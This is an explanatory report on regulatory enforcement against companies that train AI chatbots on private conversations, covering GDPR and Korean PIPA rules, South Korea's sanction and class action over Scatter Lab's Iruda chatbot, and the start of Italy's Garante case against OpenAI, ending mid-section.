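# Regulatory Enforcement Against AI Models Trained on Private Conversations

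## How private conversations become training data, and which laws apply

Companies train chatbots and other language models on very large amounts of text, some of which comes from conversations that the participants thought were private. These conversations include private messages that people send each other by email, chat or direct message, and chatbot conversations, which include both the user's messages and the AI system's replies. Since 2021, privacy regulators in South Korea, Italy, Belgium, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States have acted against companies over how they collected or used such conversations. Their measures range from negotiated promises to orders to destroy a finished model.

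Most of these regulators enforce general privacy laws that predate today's chatbots. The European Union has the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the United Kingdom kept a version of it after leaving the Union. In South Korea, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) enforces the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA). The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, relies largely on a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices.

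### Three routes from a phone to a model

Suppose Anna texts her brother Ben, "The biopsy is on Thursday. Don't tell Mum yet." Her message can end up in a model's training data in at least three ways, all without any further action from her.

Ben might export his chat history with Anna and upload it to an app that analyses relationships, which gives him a score or some advice. The company behind the app now holds both sides of the conversation, possibly going back years. If it later decides to build a chatbot, it already has natural dialogue to train it on.

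Ben might instead paste Anna's message into a chatbot and ask how to reply. The provider stores the conversation and, depending on Ben's settings, may train on it. Anna is now a third party whose words and details are in someone else's conversation log, though she hasn't agreed to any of this. The log can also move from one company to another. Google lets people import chats from other AI platforms into its Gemini chatbot, and the August 2026 version of its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* allows it to train generative models on imported chats as on any others.

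The newest route is through AI agents. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, explains in *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that an agent is a program built around a language model that breaks a request into steps and carries them out with outside tools, such as other apps and websites. Ben connects one to his mailbox and asks it to organise his week. The software retrieves Anna's message along with everything else in the account, without anyone selecting it.

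TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) describes one such product, Muse, which Meta launched in September 2026. TIME examined the agent's internal instructions and found that Muse updates its profiles every hour. It profiles its users and the people who appear in the chats, messages and emails it processes, including people who do not use Muse. The profiles record how two people met, what interests they share and what they quarrel about. Meta did not dispute the findings. It told TIME that it removes identifying details from what the agents learn and uses the result to improve the product, which does not necessarily mean training a model on the emails themselves. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) reports that several companies had planned to train models on data that agents extract from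 private message services, and that they have since promised not to.

Published policies on connected accounts tend to treat raw data from the account differently from the conversation about it. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, excludes raw content from connected services from training but includes whatever a user copies into the chat, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does not train its general models on data taken directly from a connected Gmail account unless the user submits the conversation as feedback, the user pastes or uploads the data, or ChatGPT's reply includes it. The last exception is broad because a reply that summarizes an inbox includes data from it. Users can prevent this training by turning off model training in the settings.

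Google makes a similar distinction. PC Gamer quotes documentation in which the company says it trains on "summaries, excerpts, generated media, and inferences" from users' emails and files, though not on the inbox itself. The sentence "Anna has a biopsy on Thursday" could therefore enter the training set even if Anna's text does not. For its AI search product, Google asks people not to connect apps that hold personal information they would not want in training data, which would rule out most mailboxes.

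### What happens to the text inside a chatbot

The chatbot's design determines what happens to Anna's words. A retrieval chatbot stores ready-made sentences in a response database. It compares each user's message with the stored material, ranks the possible replies by how well they fit, and sends the best match. Iruda, a South Korean companion chatbot, worked this way. If the database contains real messages, a stranger may receive a real person's sentence word for word. Removing a sentence is fairly simple, because an engineer can search for it and delete it.

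A generative model produces new text. It consists of weights, often many billions of numbers, which together turn a passage into a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The program picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

Developers set a model's weights in two stages. In pretraining, they run the model through an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. At each position, the computer compares the model's prediction with the word that came next, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. Fine-tuning continues the process on a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset to make the model good at a particular job, such as answering questions. Developers may use example conversations for this, or they may have people compare several replies and then adjust the weights towards the preferred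 kind. Chatbot conversations are especially useful for fine-tuning because they show what real users ask for and where the replies go wrong, but companies can also use them in pretraining.

After training, nobody can point to where the model holds Anna's message. Each training example slightly changes a great many weights, and its exact wording is usually lost. Sometimes, however, the model can reproduce the text, which researchers call memorisation. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* warns that this can happen with what users type into a chatbot as well as with text from the web.

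### Who trains on conversations, and how users opt out

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study led by Jennifer King of Stanford University, examined 28 policy documents from six American chatbot developers. Stanford University (2025) reported that all six train their models on users' inputs. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained only on conversations from users who had opted in. Anthropic (2025) then announced that existing users would see a pop-up and have until 8 October to decide. Stanford describes this as training by default unless the user opts out, whereas Anthropic describes it as users choosing to allow training. Both descriptions fit the pop-up, because its switch is on by default.

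OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. The user can turn off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting, file a request through the company's privacy portal, or open a Temporary Chat, which OpenAI does not train on. OpenAI trains on business customers' data only if they opt in.

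Google's Keep Activity setting controls both whether Gemini chats can be used for training and whether Gemini keeps a history of them. In March 2025, when the setting had another name, Google turned it on by default for users aged 18 or over. Turning it off disconnects Gemini from Google Workspace, including the user's mail and documents. Claude's training setting is under "Privacy", and its incognito chats are not used for training regardless of that setting.

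Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) reports that Meta also uses conversations with its assistant to personalise content and advertising, though it excludes sensitive topics such as health and religion from advertising. People in the EU can object to AI training through a form in the Facebook or Instagram privacy centre, according to Windows Central's *Meta, Facebook, and Instagram AI is coming for EU data*. King's study found that Microsoft also offers a way to opt out. Amazon's written privacy policies did not cover the subject, so the researchers had to rely on a notice in the chatbot's interface. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks in language models, reports that Elon Musk's company xAI trained its chatbot, Grok, on all user data by default in autumn 2025.

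Opting out affects only future training. After a user turns the setting off, Anthropic stops using new and stored chats in future training runs, but the data remain in models it has already trained or begun to train, according to its page *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* Opting out also does not prevent every future use of chats. OpenAI warns that if ChatGPT users who have opted out click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, the entire conversation may be used for training. Anthropic may still train its internal safety models on conversations that its safety filters flag. Gemini's settings do not control Google's use of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services.

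### The people who read the chats

Companies often use human reviewers to improve their chatbots. Google's reviewers, some of whom work for outside firms, judge whether Gemini's replies were inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones. Google separates the chats from the user's account before sending them to service providers. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* describes an in-app warning about human review, which advised users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see.

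OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to rate real ChatGPT conversations in a programme known internally as Project Lily. The news site 404 Media uncovered the programme, and Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, discusses the legal issues. The contractors do not see usernames, but they do see a summary of what ChatGPT has remembered about the user, which sometimes indicates the user's region and earlier uses of the chatbot. OpenAI filters the text to remove personal information but acknowledges that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers.

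*AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025) reports that some contractors for Meta told reporters they could see phone numbers and email addresses, and two said they had seen selfies that users had sent to the chatbot. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it deliberately limits what contractors see, but that those who work on personalisation may access certain personal information.

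Removing the account name protects Ben better than it protects Anna, whose name and diagnosis may be in the text. It also doesn't settle whether the company has told its users enough. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that the duty to inform people arises when the company collects their data. Constantin points out that it therefore makes no difference to this duty whether a contractor could work out who wrote a given prompt.

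### What the law requires

Privacy law applies only to personal data, which the glossary of the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) defines as any information about a living person who is identified or identifiable. "Processing" covers nearly anything a company can do with such data, from collecting to erasing. Anna's text names nobody except "Mum", but Ben's chat history shows who sent it, so the text is personal data. A company can pseudonymise the text by replacing her name with a code, so that identifying her requires additional information. The data remain personal when held by a company that has that information.

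Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, a company must collect personal data for a stated purpose and must not later use it in a way incompatible with that purpose. Ben uploaded his messages to learn something about a relationship. Building a commercial chatbot is a different purpose, so the company would have to show that the two are compatible or establish a new legal basis for the new use.

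Every use also needs a legal basis. The GDPR lists six, but three of them (a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, and a public task) seldom fit commercial AI training. The other three are consent, contract and legitimate interest. According to its Gemini policy, Google relies on contract to answer a user's questions, on legitimate interest to improve and train its models, and on consent for certain extras, such as using voice recordings to improve its services.

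Consent under the GDPR requires a clear affirmative act, so silence or a pre-ticked box does not count. A company that trains on conversations by default therefore cannot normally rely on consent. It will usually claim a legitimate interest instead, which gives people a right to object. Privacy International argues that legitimate interest is the only basis that could apply to training a language model. This is most convincing for text from the web, because a developer has no practical way to ask the people who wrote it. A chatbot provider could ask its own users, but not people who aren't users, such as Anna.

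The legitimate-interest test has three steps:

1. The company must have a real and lawful interest. Making a chatbot more accurate would normally qualify.
2. The use of the data must be necessary for that interest. If the company could get much the same improvement from volunteers' conversations, or from chats without the personal details, it fails here.
3. People's interests and rights must not outweigh the company's interest. This depends on how sensitive the data are, whether people could reasonably expect the use, whether children are among them, and what safeguards the company offers.

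Most disputes are about necessity and the final balance. An easy opt-out helps the company's case with Ben but does little with Anna, who does not know there is anything to opt out of.

The GDPR is stricter about special category data, which reveal health, sexual orientation, religion and similar matters. A company may not use such data unless it has a legal basis and one of the GDPR's listed exceptions also applies. Legitimate interest is not one of those exceptions, and for private conversations explicit consent is usually the only realistic one. Ben can give explicit consent for facts about his own health, but not for his sister's biopsy.

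PIPA relies more on consent. A company asking for consent must tell people what it will collect, for what purpose and for how long, and that they may refuse. Using the data for another purpose normally requires further consent, and sensitive information such as health data requires separate consent. The act also recognises other grounds for processing data, including contract and a narrow version of legitimate interest. It lets companies use pseudonymised data without consent for statistics, scientific research and archiving in the public interest, an exception that would clearly appeal to AI developers.

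In the EU, the regulator of the country where a company has its main establishment is the lead authority for its cross-border cases. Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Data Protection Commission in Dublin leads on them. The other national regulators can object to its draft decisions, and if they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, settles the dispute. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so each national regulator can proceed against it alone. This is why the Italian regulator has been able to act against American chatbot makers.

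### Why a conversation is harder than a form

Privacy law is easiest to apply to data collected through something like a web form, where one person fills in labeled fields and the company chooses the questions. A company that does not want to handle health data can leave out the question about health.

A conversation has at least two parties, and the company usually has a relationship with only one of them. The Data Protection Commission says that people who write to someone whose inbox is connected to an AI agent are unlikely to know the agent exists. In a 2025 objection form, according to a copy that a private person posted online, Meta undertakes not to train on private messages unless the user "or someone in the chat" shares them with its AI, so each person's protection depends on the others in the chat. Anthropic has a separate privacy policy for non-users, but it can help only those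 who suspect that their details are in someone else's chat.

Conversations are also unstructured, so an engineer can't remove health information just by deleting a "diagnosis" column. A filter has to recognise from context that "Thursday" refers to a hospital appointment. Software can find phone numbers and email addresses with some reliability, but it has much more trouble detecting a remark that identifies someone only to people who know the family.

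People also volunteer sensitive facts. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, of whom 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts. Yet nearly half had discussed health with the chatbot, and over a third their finances. A provider that trains on ordinary conversations at scale should therefore expect to take in special category data.

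### What a regulator can order

The best-known sanction is a fine, which under the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A fine punishes past conduct and may deter others, but the company keeps its data and model unless the regulator orders otherwise.

A processing ban stops the company from using certain data, temporarily or permanently. If the service cannot run without that data, the ban effectively closes it in the regulator's country. Under a compliance order, the service can continue, but the company must make specific changes by a deadline, such as adding a clearer notice to users or a working age check. Regulators also obtain voluntary commitments, which are quicker to secure than a formal decision but leave fewer public findings about what the law requires.

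If a company is ordered to delete unlawful messages, erasing them from a retrieval chatbot's response database stops the chatbot from sending them, but erasing them from a generative model developer's servers leaves the model's weights unchanged. A model deletion order requires the company to destroy the trained model or algorithm itself, a remedy that American lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. This is the most expensive remedy for the company, because the weights combine what the model learned from lawful and unlawful data, and destroying them loses both. Unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, would be a cheaper substitute if regulators could rely on it.

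## South Korea's sanction of the Iruda companion chatbot

On 28 April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) penalised Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, for using its customers' private messages to build a chatbot. This was the commission's first sanction of an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data, according to *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*, a summary by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank.

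Scatter Lab launched Iruda, a chatbot that played a 20-year-old college student, on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. It attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month. In early January, Choi reported in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* that 85% of its users were teenagers and that users had already held 70 million conversations with it.

### From dating advice to a chatbot

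The messages came from two older Scatter Lab apps, Text At and Science of Love. Like Ben, who uploaded his chat history with Anna, users of Science of Love submitted their conversations from KakaoTalk, a popular South Korean messaging app. The service analysed them and gave dating advice.

The PIPC found that Scatter Lab used about 9.4 billion of these messages to develop and run Iruda between February 2020 and January 2021. They came from some 600,000 users, an average of more than 15,000 messages per user. The other people in these conversations may never have installed either app.

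Scatter Lab used the messages in two ways. First, it trained Iruda's model on all 9.4 billion of them, without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses they contained. The model learned from them which replies suit which messages. Iruda was a retrieval chatbot, meaning it selected stored replies instead of generating new ones, so its users could not make the model output its training data. To recover that data, someone would have needed the model itself and a way to extract text from its weights.

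The company also built a response database of about 100 million KakaoTalk sentences written by women in their twenties, the age and sex of Iruda's character. Iruda's users were therefore reading things that real women had written to somebody else. If a user asked Iruda where she lived, the best match might be a sentence in which one of those women had told her boyfriend her address. Users needed no technical skill to get this data and could come across it by accident.

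### How the messages came to light

Iruda first drew complaints for vulgar, racist and homophobic replies. Then people who had used Science of Love began to suspect that the chatbot was repeating their own conversations. Choi writes that real names, bank account numbers and account holders' names had reportedly appeared unaltered. Users started a hashtag campaign to stop the service.

Scatter Lab apologised for not telling users specifically that it would use their data in a new service. It maintained that it had de-identified all the training data, and it offered to delete the data of anyone who objected. The Asia Business Daily reported in January 2021 that the company still saw "no legal issue" in how it had collected the conversations, while users demanded that it destroy all of them.

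The PIPC opened its investigation on 12 January. A day later four civic groups, including the Lawyers for a Democratic Society, called for strict punishment, as Choi Seok-jin reported in *Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation*. The commission consulted industry, lawyers and academics and held several meetings before deciding. Its chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said afterwards that even the experts had disagreed.

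### The eight violations

The PIPC found eight violations of PIPA. Jo lists them by service in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*.

| Service | What Scatter Lab did |
|---|---|
| Text At and Science of Love | Failed to inform users clearly and obtain their consent |
| Text At and Science of Love | Collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent |
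| Text At and Science of Love | Processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent |
| Text At and Science of Love | Kept the data of people who had closed their accounts |
| Text At and Science of Love | Neither destroyed nor separately stored the data of users inactive for over a year |
| Iruda | Collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent |
| Iruda | Used KakaoTalk messages for training and operation, beyond the purpose of collection |
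| GitHub | Published pseudonymised data containing details that could identify people |

Five of the eight violations concern the older apps and would have occurred even if Scatter Lab had never built a chatbot. The company used the messages beyond the purpose it had collected them for, and this finding has the widest consequences for AI developers.

Scatter Lab defended itself on this point by citing its privacy policies, which listed "new service development" among the uses of the data. The company treated anyone who logged in to Text At or Science of Love as having agreed. The PIPC rejected this defence because users could not have foreseen Iruda from those words. Park (2021) explains in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*, a commentary in a Korean law journal, that the commission did not think users had agreed to a new service that could reveal their conversations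 to other people. The commission also considered that such a use limited users' control over their own data and exposed them to harm they could not predict.

This reasoning fits the response database better than the training. Iruda showed the stored sentences to strangers, whereas a message that the company used only for training had just a small effect on a ranking model. The PIPC nevertheless held that both uses went beyond the original purpose. Under its approach, a company needs valid consent to train on private messages even if no outsider reads them.

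Park's account also helps explain why a company would write such a vague clause. When it collects the data, it may not know what it will build in three years, and asking every user for fresh consent later is difficult. Broad wording avoids that difficulty, but users are then agreeing to something nobody has yet described, and the PIPC would not accept that as consent. Yoon said that companies must clearly inform people and obtain their explicit consent before reusing data from one service in another.

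A clearer clause would have repaired Scatter Lab's position with its users, but it would not have helped the people those users were talking to, who were never asked to log in. Jo's list includes no separate violation for them.

The PIPC counted more than 200,000 children under 14 across Text At, Science of Love and Iruda. None of the three services checked users' ages at registration, so Scatter Lab could not know which users needed a guardian's consent. The count includes children who only chatted with Iruda, so it does not mean that a third of the 600,000 people whose messages were used in training were children.

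### The files on GitHub

One of the violations involved GitHub, a site where programmers share code. From October 2019 to January 2021, Scatter Lab published AI models there along with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages. The messages contained 22 given names without surnames and 34 place names, and showed people's gender and whether the two correspondents were friends or lovers. Park and Jo both describe the places as districts and neighbourhoods, but the Future of Privacy Forum's English summary says the place names excluded this level of detail.

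PIPA allows companies to share pseudonymised data in some circumstances, but Article 28-2(2) forbids them to include information that someone could use to identify a particular person. The PIPC held that Scatter Lab had broken this rule by supplying such information to an unlimited number of people. A given name is a weak identifier by itself, but a colleague or an ex-boyfriend might be able to identify someone from a given name, a neighbourhood and a relationship.

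The release was tiny compared with the 9.4 billion messages used in training, but anyone could download the files for about 15 months. Scatter Lab could take down its own copy but could not retrieve any copies that others had downloaded.

### A penalty of 172 won per user

Scatter Lab had to pay 103.3 million won, or about $92,900. *Kr* (2021), the privacy blogger Dissent's repost of a Yonhap News report, breaks this down into a 55.5 million won surcharge and a 47.8 million won administrative fine. Under Korean law, regulators generally base a surcharge on the company's revenue, while an administrative fine punishes particular breaches of duty.

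The total Scatter Lab paid comes to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 users. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a legal guide, reports that administrative penalties under PIPA totaled 9.1 billion won in 2021. Scatter Lab's share was little more than 1%.

Penalties have since grown much larger. In June 2026, the PIPC fined the online retailer Coupang about 423 billion won for privacy violations that included a breach affecting more than 37 million users. The Korea Times' *Court rejects injunction lawsuit by Coupang over data breach-related fine* (2026) reports that this was the largest fine the commission had ever imposed on a single company, and that a Seoul court rejected Coupang's challenge in November. The fine was roughly 11,400 won per affected user, about 66 times the figure for Scatter Lab.

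The comparison reflects the two companies' revenue more than the seriousness of what they did. Coupang's breach exposed names, phone numbers and delivery details, whereas Scatter Lab took intimate conversations and used them deliberately. A penalty tied to revenue is light for a start-up with few sales, however many people's messages it holds, and raising the percentage changes this only a little. *A '10% hacking fine' that benefits only the government* (Kim, 2026) reports that the government's cap on fines for data leaks is increasing from 3% to 10% of total revenue. As its title indicates, critics object that the victims get none of the money.

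### What Scatter Lab had to delete

On 15 January 2021, three months before the decision, Scatter Lab announced that it would discard Iruda's database and the deep-learning model behind the chatbot. It planned to do this as soon as the PIPC and the Korea Internet & Security Agency finished their investigations (Koo, *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*).

The announcement did not cover the original conversations, which Scatter Lab said it had collected with consent. The company said it would delete these only for users who asked, and it promised to keep their conversations out of future models. This implied that it could train a later model on everyone else's. The other person in a conversation, who had no account with Scatter Lab, would have found it hard to request deletion.

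The destruction of the model appears to have been the company's own decision. Jo reports that the PIPC issued corrective orders along with the penalty, and Scatter Lab agreed to carry them out. Neither Jo nor the Future of Privacy Forum mentions an order to destroy the model or the response database. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, published by an association of privacy professionals, also supports this conclusion. It describes the Scatter Lab case as confirming that PIPA covers AI training data, but dates real model deletion in South Korea to January 2025, when the PIPC ordered the payment company Alipay to erase an algorithm.

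The commission found that Scatter Lab was still holding data from closed accounts, which it should already have destroyed. For users inactive for more than a year, the company had to either destroy the data or store it separately. Neither duty depends on AI, and complying with them would not have changed the model's weights.

Scatter Lab's January promise was therefore broader than anything the PIPC is known to have ordered. It was also harder to enforce, and neither the company nor the commission seems to have publicly confirmed that Scatter Lab kept it.

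When Scatter Lab announced the destruction, it also argued that the system had been safe. It said that the database consisted of separate, de-identified sentences and that the model had learned only patterns of conversation, stored as vector values (lists of numbers). The company concluded that there was "absolutely no risk" of a leak.

This argument is weak for the database because a single sentence can contain a name and a bank account number, even if splitting conversations into sentences makes it harder to reconstruct someone's life from Iruda's replies. The point about vectors is stronger, at least for a model that could only rank sentences. It does not prove that the model contained no personal data, because storing information as numbers does not by itself stop people from recovering it.

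### The lawsuit and the scientific-research defence

Users who wanted compensation had to sue. About 300 people were ready to join a collective action by 22 January 2021, according to Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in the plaintiffs' favour on 12 June 2025. *South Korean AI developer ordered to compensate victims in privacy-breach class action* (Lee, 2025) describes the plaintiffs as users of the chatbot, but the people who had begun preparing a suit in January 2021 were users of Science of Love.

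The court awarded up to 400,000 won per person, according to law firm Hogan Lovells' summary of the judgment, *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab (Seoul Eastern District Court’s Civil Division)*. The court agreed with the PIPC that Scatter Lab had not obtained clear and meaningful consent. It also rejected two arguments that would have made consent unnecessary: that the company had sufficiently pseudonymised the data, and that training Iruda was scientific research.

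The two arguments are linked because PIPA's exception for scientific research covers only pseudonymised data. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Personal Information Protection Act* (2020), the official English text of the version then in force, defines research broadly, including technological development and privately funded research. A company's research can therefore qualify even if the company hopes to profit from the results.

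Scatter Lab's reading had some support among lawyers. Two weeks after the PIPC's decision, the law firm Shin & Kim told clients in *Legal Issues in Using Unstructured Data in Light of the PIPC's 'Iruda' Sanction* (2021) that the act allowed pseudonymisation for developing new services. It recommended that companies consider this route for conversations and other free text. Park, a partner at the firm, takes the same view in his article.

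The research defence is strongest for the training. Developing a better conversational model is technological development in the ordinary sense, and the training did not require anyone outside the company to see a message. Sending stored sentences to hundreds of thousands of Facebook users is much harder to describe as research, because by then Scatter Lab was operating a product and the sentences were its content.

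Even for the training, the defence works only if the company pseudonymised the data first. Scatter Lab said that it had de-identified everything it used for training, but the PIPC found that it had taken no steps to delete or encrypt the names, phone numbers and addresses. Shin & Kim and Park report that the PIPC also objected to the lack of pseudonymisation in the response database. If those findings are right, a court could reject the defence without deciding whether commercial AI training counts as scientific research. The timing is also a problem for the defence, because the exception for pseudonymised data took effect in August 2020, about six months after Scatter Lab had started using the messages for Iruda.

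A later case suggests that the exception is still useful to companies that do pseudonymise data. Five customers of a mobile phone company sued to stop it from pseudonymising their data for research, statistics and archiving. They won in the Seoul High Court in December 2023, but in July 2025 the Supreme Court of Korea (2025) set that judgment aside and sent the case back. The customers were objecting in advance to a use that the act permits without consent. The plaintiffs against Scatter Lab had a stronger case because they could argue that the company had never met the conditions for that use.

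Scatter Lab has appealed the damages, as MLex's *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* reports. No ruling had become public by early December 2026.

The highest award is more than 2,300 times the 172 won per user that Scatter Lab paid in penalties. The lawsuit is still not a heavy sanction, because only plaintiffs can receive awards. If all 300 original participants had received the highest award, the total would have been 120 million won, slightly more than the PIPC's penalty. Paying the same amount to all 600,000 users would have cost Scatter Lab 240 billion won.

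### Can anyone strip the names from a chat?

Park objects to the decision mainly on practical grounds. The legal route for training without consent depends on pseudonymisation, and he considers it extremely difficult to find and remove all the personal data in free text. A company also can't easily tell how thorough it has to be. He suggests that the authorities should not punish a company for missing identifying details unless it acted deliberately or with gross negligence. His firm advises companies on such matters, so he is not neutral, but research on conversational data largely supports his view that complete removal is difficult.

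*EmotionLines* (2018), a collection of dialogues for studying emotion, is an early example. Its creators worked partly with private chat logs, which they first ran through software that recognises names of people, places and organisations. The software missed names in lowercase, foreign names and email addresses, all of which are common in chats, so people had to check the messages by hand. Because the participants' friends had not joined the study, the team also paid a professional editor to rewrite every message the friends had sent. The friends were in Anna's position, and the researchers decided that masking names did not protect them enough.

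Names are also harder to detect in Korean because small grammatical endings attach directly to them, so a program can't rely on a space to show where a name ends. *TIDES* (2026), a dataset of team conversations in Korean and English, reports that when software searched the Korean text for fixed patterns, 91% of the passages it flagged were false positives. A language model that judges words in context did much better, but its output still needed 375 corrections by hand in 48,697 segments of speech. At that rate, people would have to find and correct about 72 million errors in 9.4 billion messages.

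Thorough cleaning can also make the data less useful. *KLUE* (2021), a set of Korean-language tests and models published a month after the PIPC's decision, describes a trade-off between removing personal information and a model's performance. For the small test sets, people read the sentences and discarded any that contained personal information. For the huge pretraining collection, the team replaced only 16 types of information that a program can detect by pattern alone, as it can with phone numbers but not with most names.

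*CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional support by AI, is a more recent example of how companion chatbot research can treat private conversations carefully. It started from tens of thousands of real conversations, replaced names with roles such as "the user's mother" to keep the relationships clear, and turned dates into phrases such as "three days ago". These changes were meant to prevent identification through combinations of details as well as through names. A language model then rewrote the conversations, and people reviewed the results. The paper released an abstraction of each conversation instead of the original messages.

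Rewriting of this kind could work well for a response database, where each stored sentence only has to sound natural and the company can replace the original altogether. It is less attractive for training, because developers want real messages for the slang, mistakes and small personal references that rewriting removes. Scatter Lab also did not have access in 2020 to language models that could do the job well and cheaply.

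According to the PIPC's findings, Scatter Lab left phone numbers in the training data that simple software can detect, rather than just missing a few names after trying to remove them all. Park's proposed protection for honest mistakes would not have covered that.

The technical objection also works against the companies that raise it. If nobody can reliably pseudonymise chat text, large collections of private messages do not qualify for an exception that requires pseudonymised data, and developers need consent to use them. Park recognises that existing law leaves companies in a difficult position and considers a regulatory sandbox, in which the government suspends certain rules for a trial period. He concludes that sandboxes fit poorly with rules protecting individual rights and would prefer new legislation that defines which uses of data are fair.

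### What has changed in the law since

The next major revision of PIPA did not add such a rule for AI training. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Personal Information Protection Act* (2023) keeps the exception for pseudonymised data, including the research purpose that Scatter Lab invoked.

The PIPC has relied more on advice. Along with the Iruda decision, it announced a checklist for AI developers to review their own handling of personal data and offered them on-site consultations. Chambers describes a more formal arrangement in 2025, in which a company planning a new AI service can work out with the commission how PIPA should apply to it. The PIPC also answers other legal questions about AI case by case. This gives developers some certainty before they spend money on training, but it is less useful to the people whose messages are involved, who are not party to the discussion.

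In July 2026, the commission fined TikTok and Apple a combined 10.558 billion won for collecting and using personal data without a lawful basis. It again held, as it had in 2021, that consent is invalid if users do not clearly understand what a company will do with their data (Financial News, *Targeted Ads Hidden Behind “Mandatory Consent” Lead to 10.558 Billion Won*, 2026).

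## Italy's fine on ChatGPT and its annulment

In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million over the launch of ChatGPT and the training of the models behind it. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether the training was lawful.

Scatter Lab had trained Iruda on private messages it already held from older apps. OpenAI drew mainly on web pages and people's conversations with ChatGPT. It used the two at different stages of training, and the Garante set partly different requirements for each.

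### A leak and an emergency ban

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023, a bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats in place of their own. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that imposed the fine, the bug could also reveal subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. It affected 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period, including up to 440 people in Italy. OpenAI fixed it the same day.

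The GDPR generally gives a company 72 hours to report such a leak to the regulator. OpenAI met the deadline but reported to the Irish authority, because it was about to set up a subsidiary in Dublin. It did so a day later, on 24 March. The Garante, which had learned of the leak from the press, held that OpenAI should have notified it directly, because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when the leak happened and so no lead authority.

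The bug was unrelated to training, but it prompted the Garante to examine the whole service. On 30 March its president issued an emergency order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. He objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data and had no legal basis for training on it. He also objected that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages although its terms set a minimum of 13. OpenAI then took ChatGPT offline in Italy.

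### The conditions for ChatGPT's return

The ban lasted about four weeks. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions for suspending it, most of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April.

OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it trained its models, addressed to both ChatGPT users and people who had never used it. Users had to be able to read the notice before registering. The company also had to offer online tools for objecting to training and for correcting false statements about a person. If a correction was technically impossible, it had to delete the person's data. Two other conditions dealt with age checks. The last required an information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online, with contents agreed in advance with the Garante.

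One condition required OpenAI to stop citing contract as a legal basis for training on users' data and to choose between consent and legitimate interest. A contract justifies only the processing that a company needs to provide what the user asked for, and ChatGPT can answer a user's question without later training on it. OpenAI maintained that it had cited contract only for running the service. It chose legitimate interest for training, which meant it also had to give users an easy way to opt out.

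On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven conditions, and the Garante let ChatGPT return. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI promised to make its existing opt-out form for users more visible and to add a new form for people in the EU. OpenAI had made less progress on corrections, which it said it was still researching. It later told the Garante that it tried to correct false statements about people through further training and, if that failed, stopped ChatGPT from giving out the person's information. Blocking the output this way does not remove anything from the model's weights.

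By the 15 May deadline for the information campaign, OpenAI had arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, bought space in two national papers, put up a web page and begun work on a video. It had not agreed any of this with the Garante, which objected strongly and doubted that the campaign would reach enough people. OpenAI then offered to arrange television and radio messages, but the Garante considered those plans inadequate too.

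### The finding on training

The Garante sent OpenAI formal charges on 26 January 2024. The company had 30 days to respond, according to the regulator's press release, *ChatGPT* (Garante Privacy, 2024).

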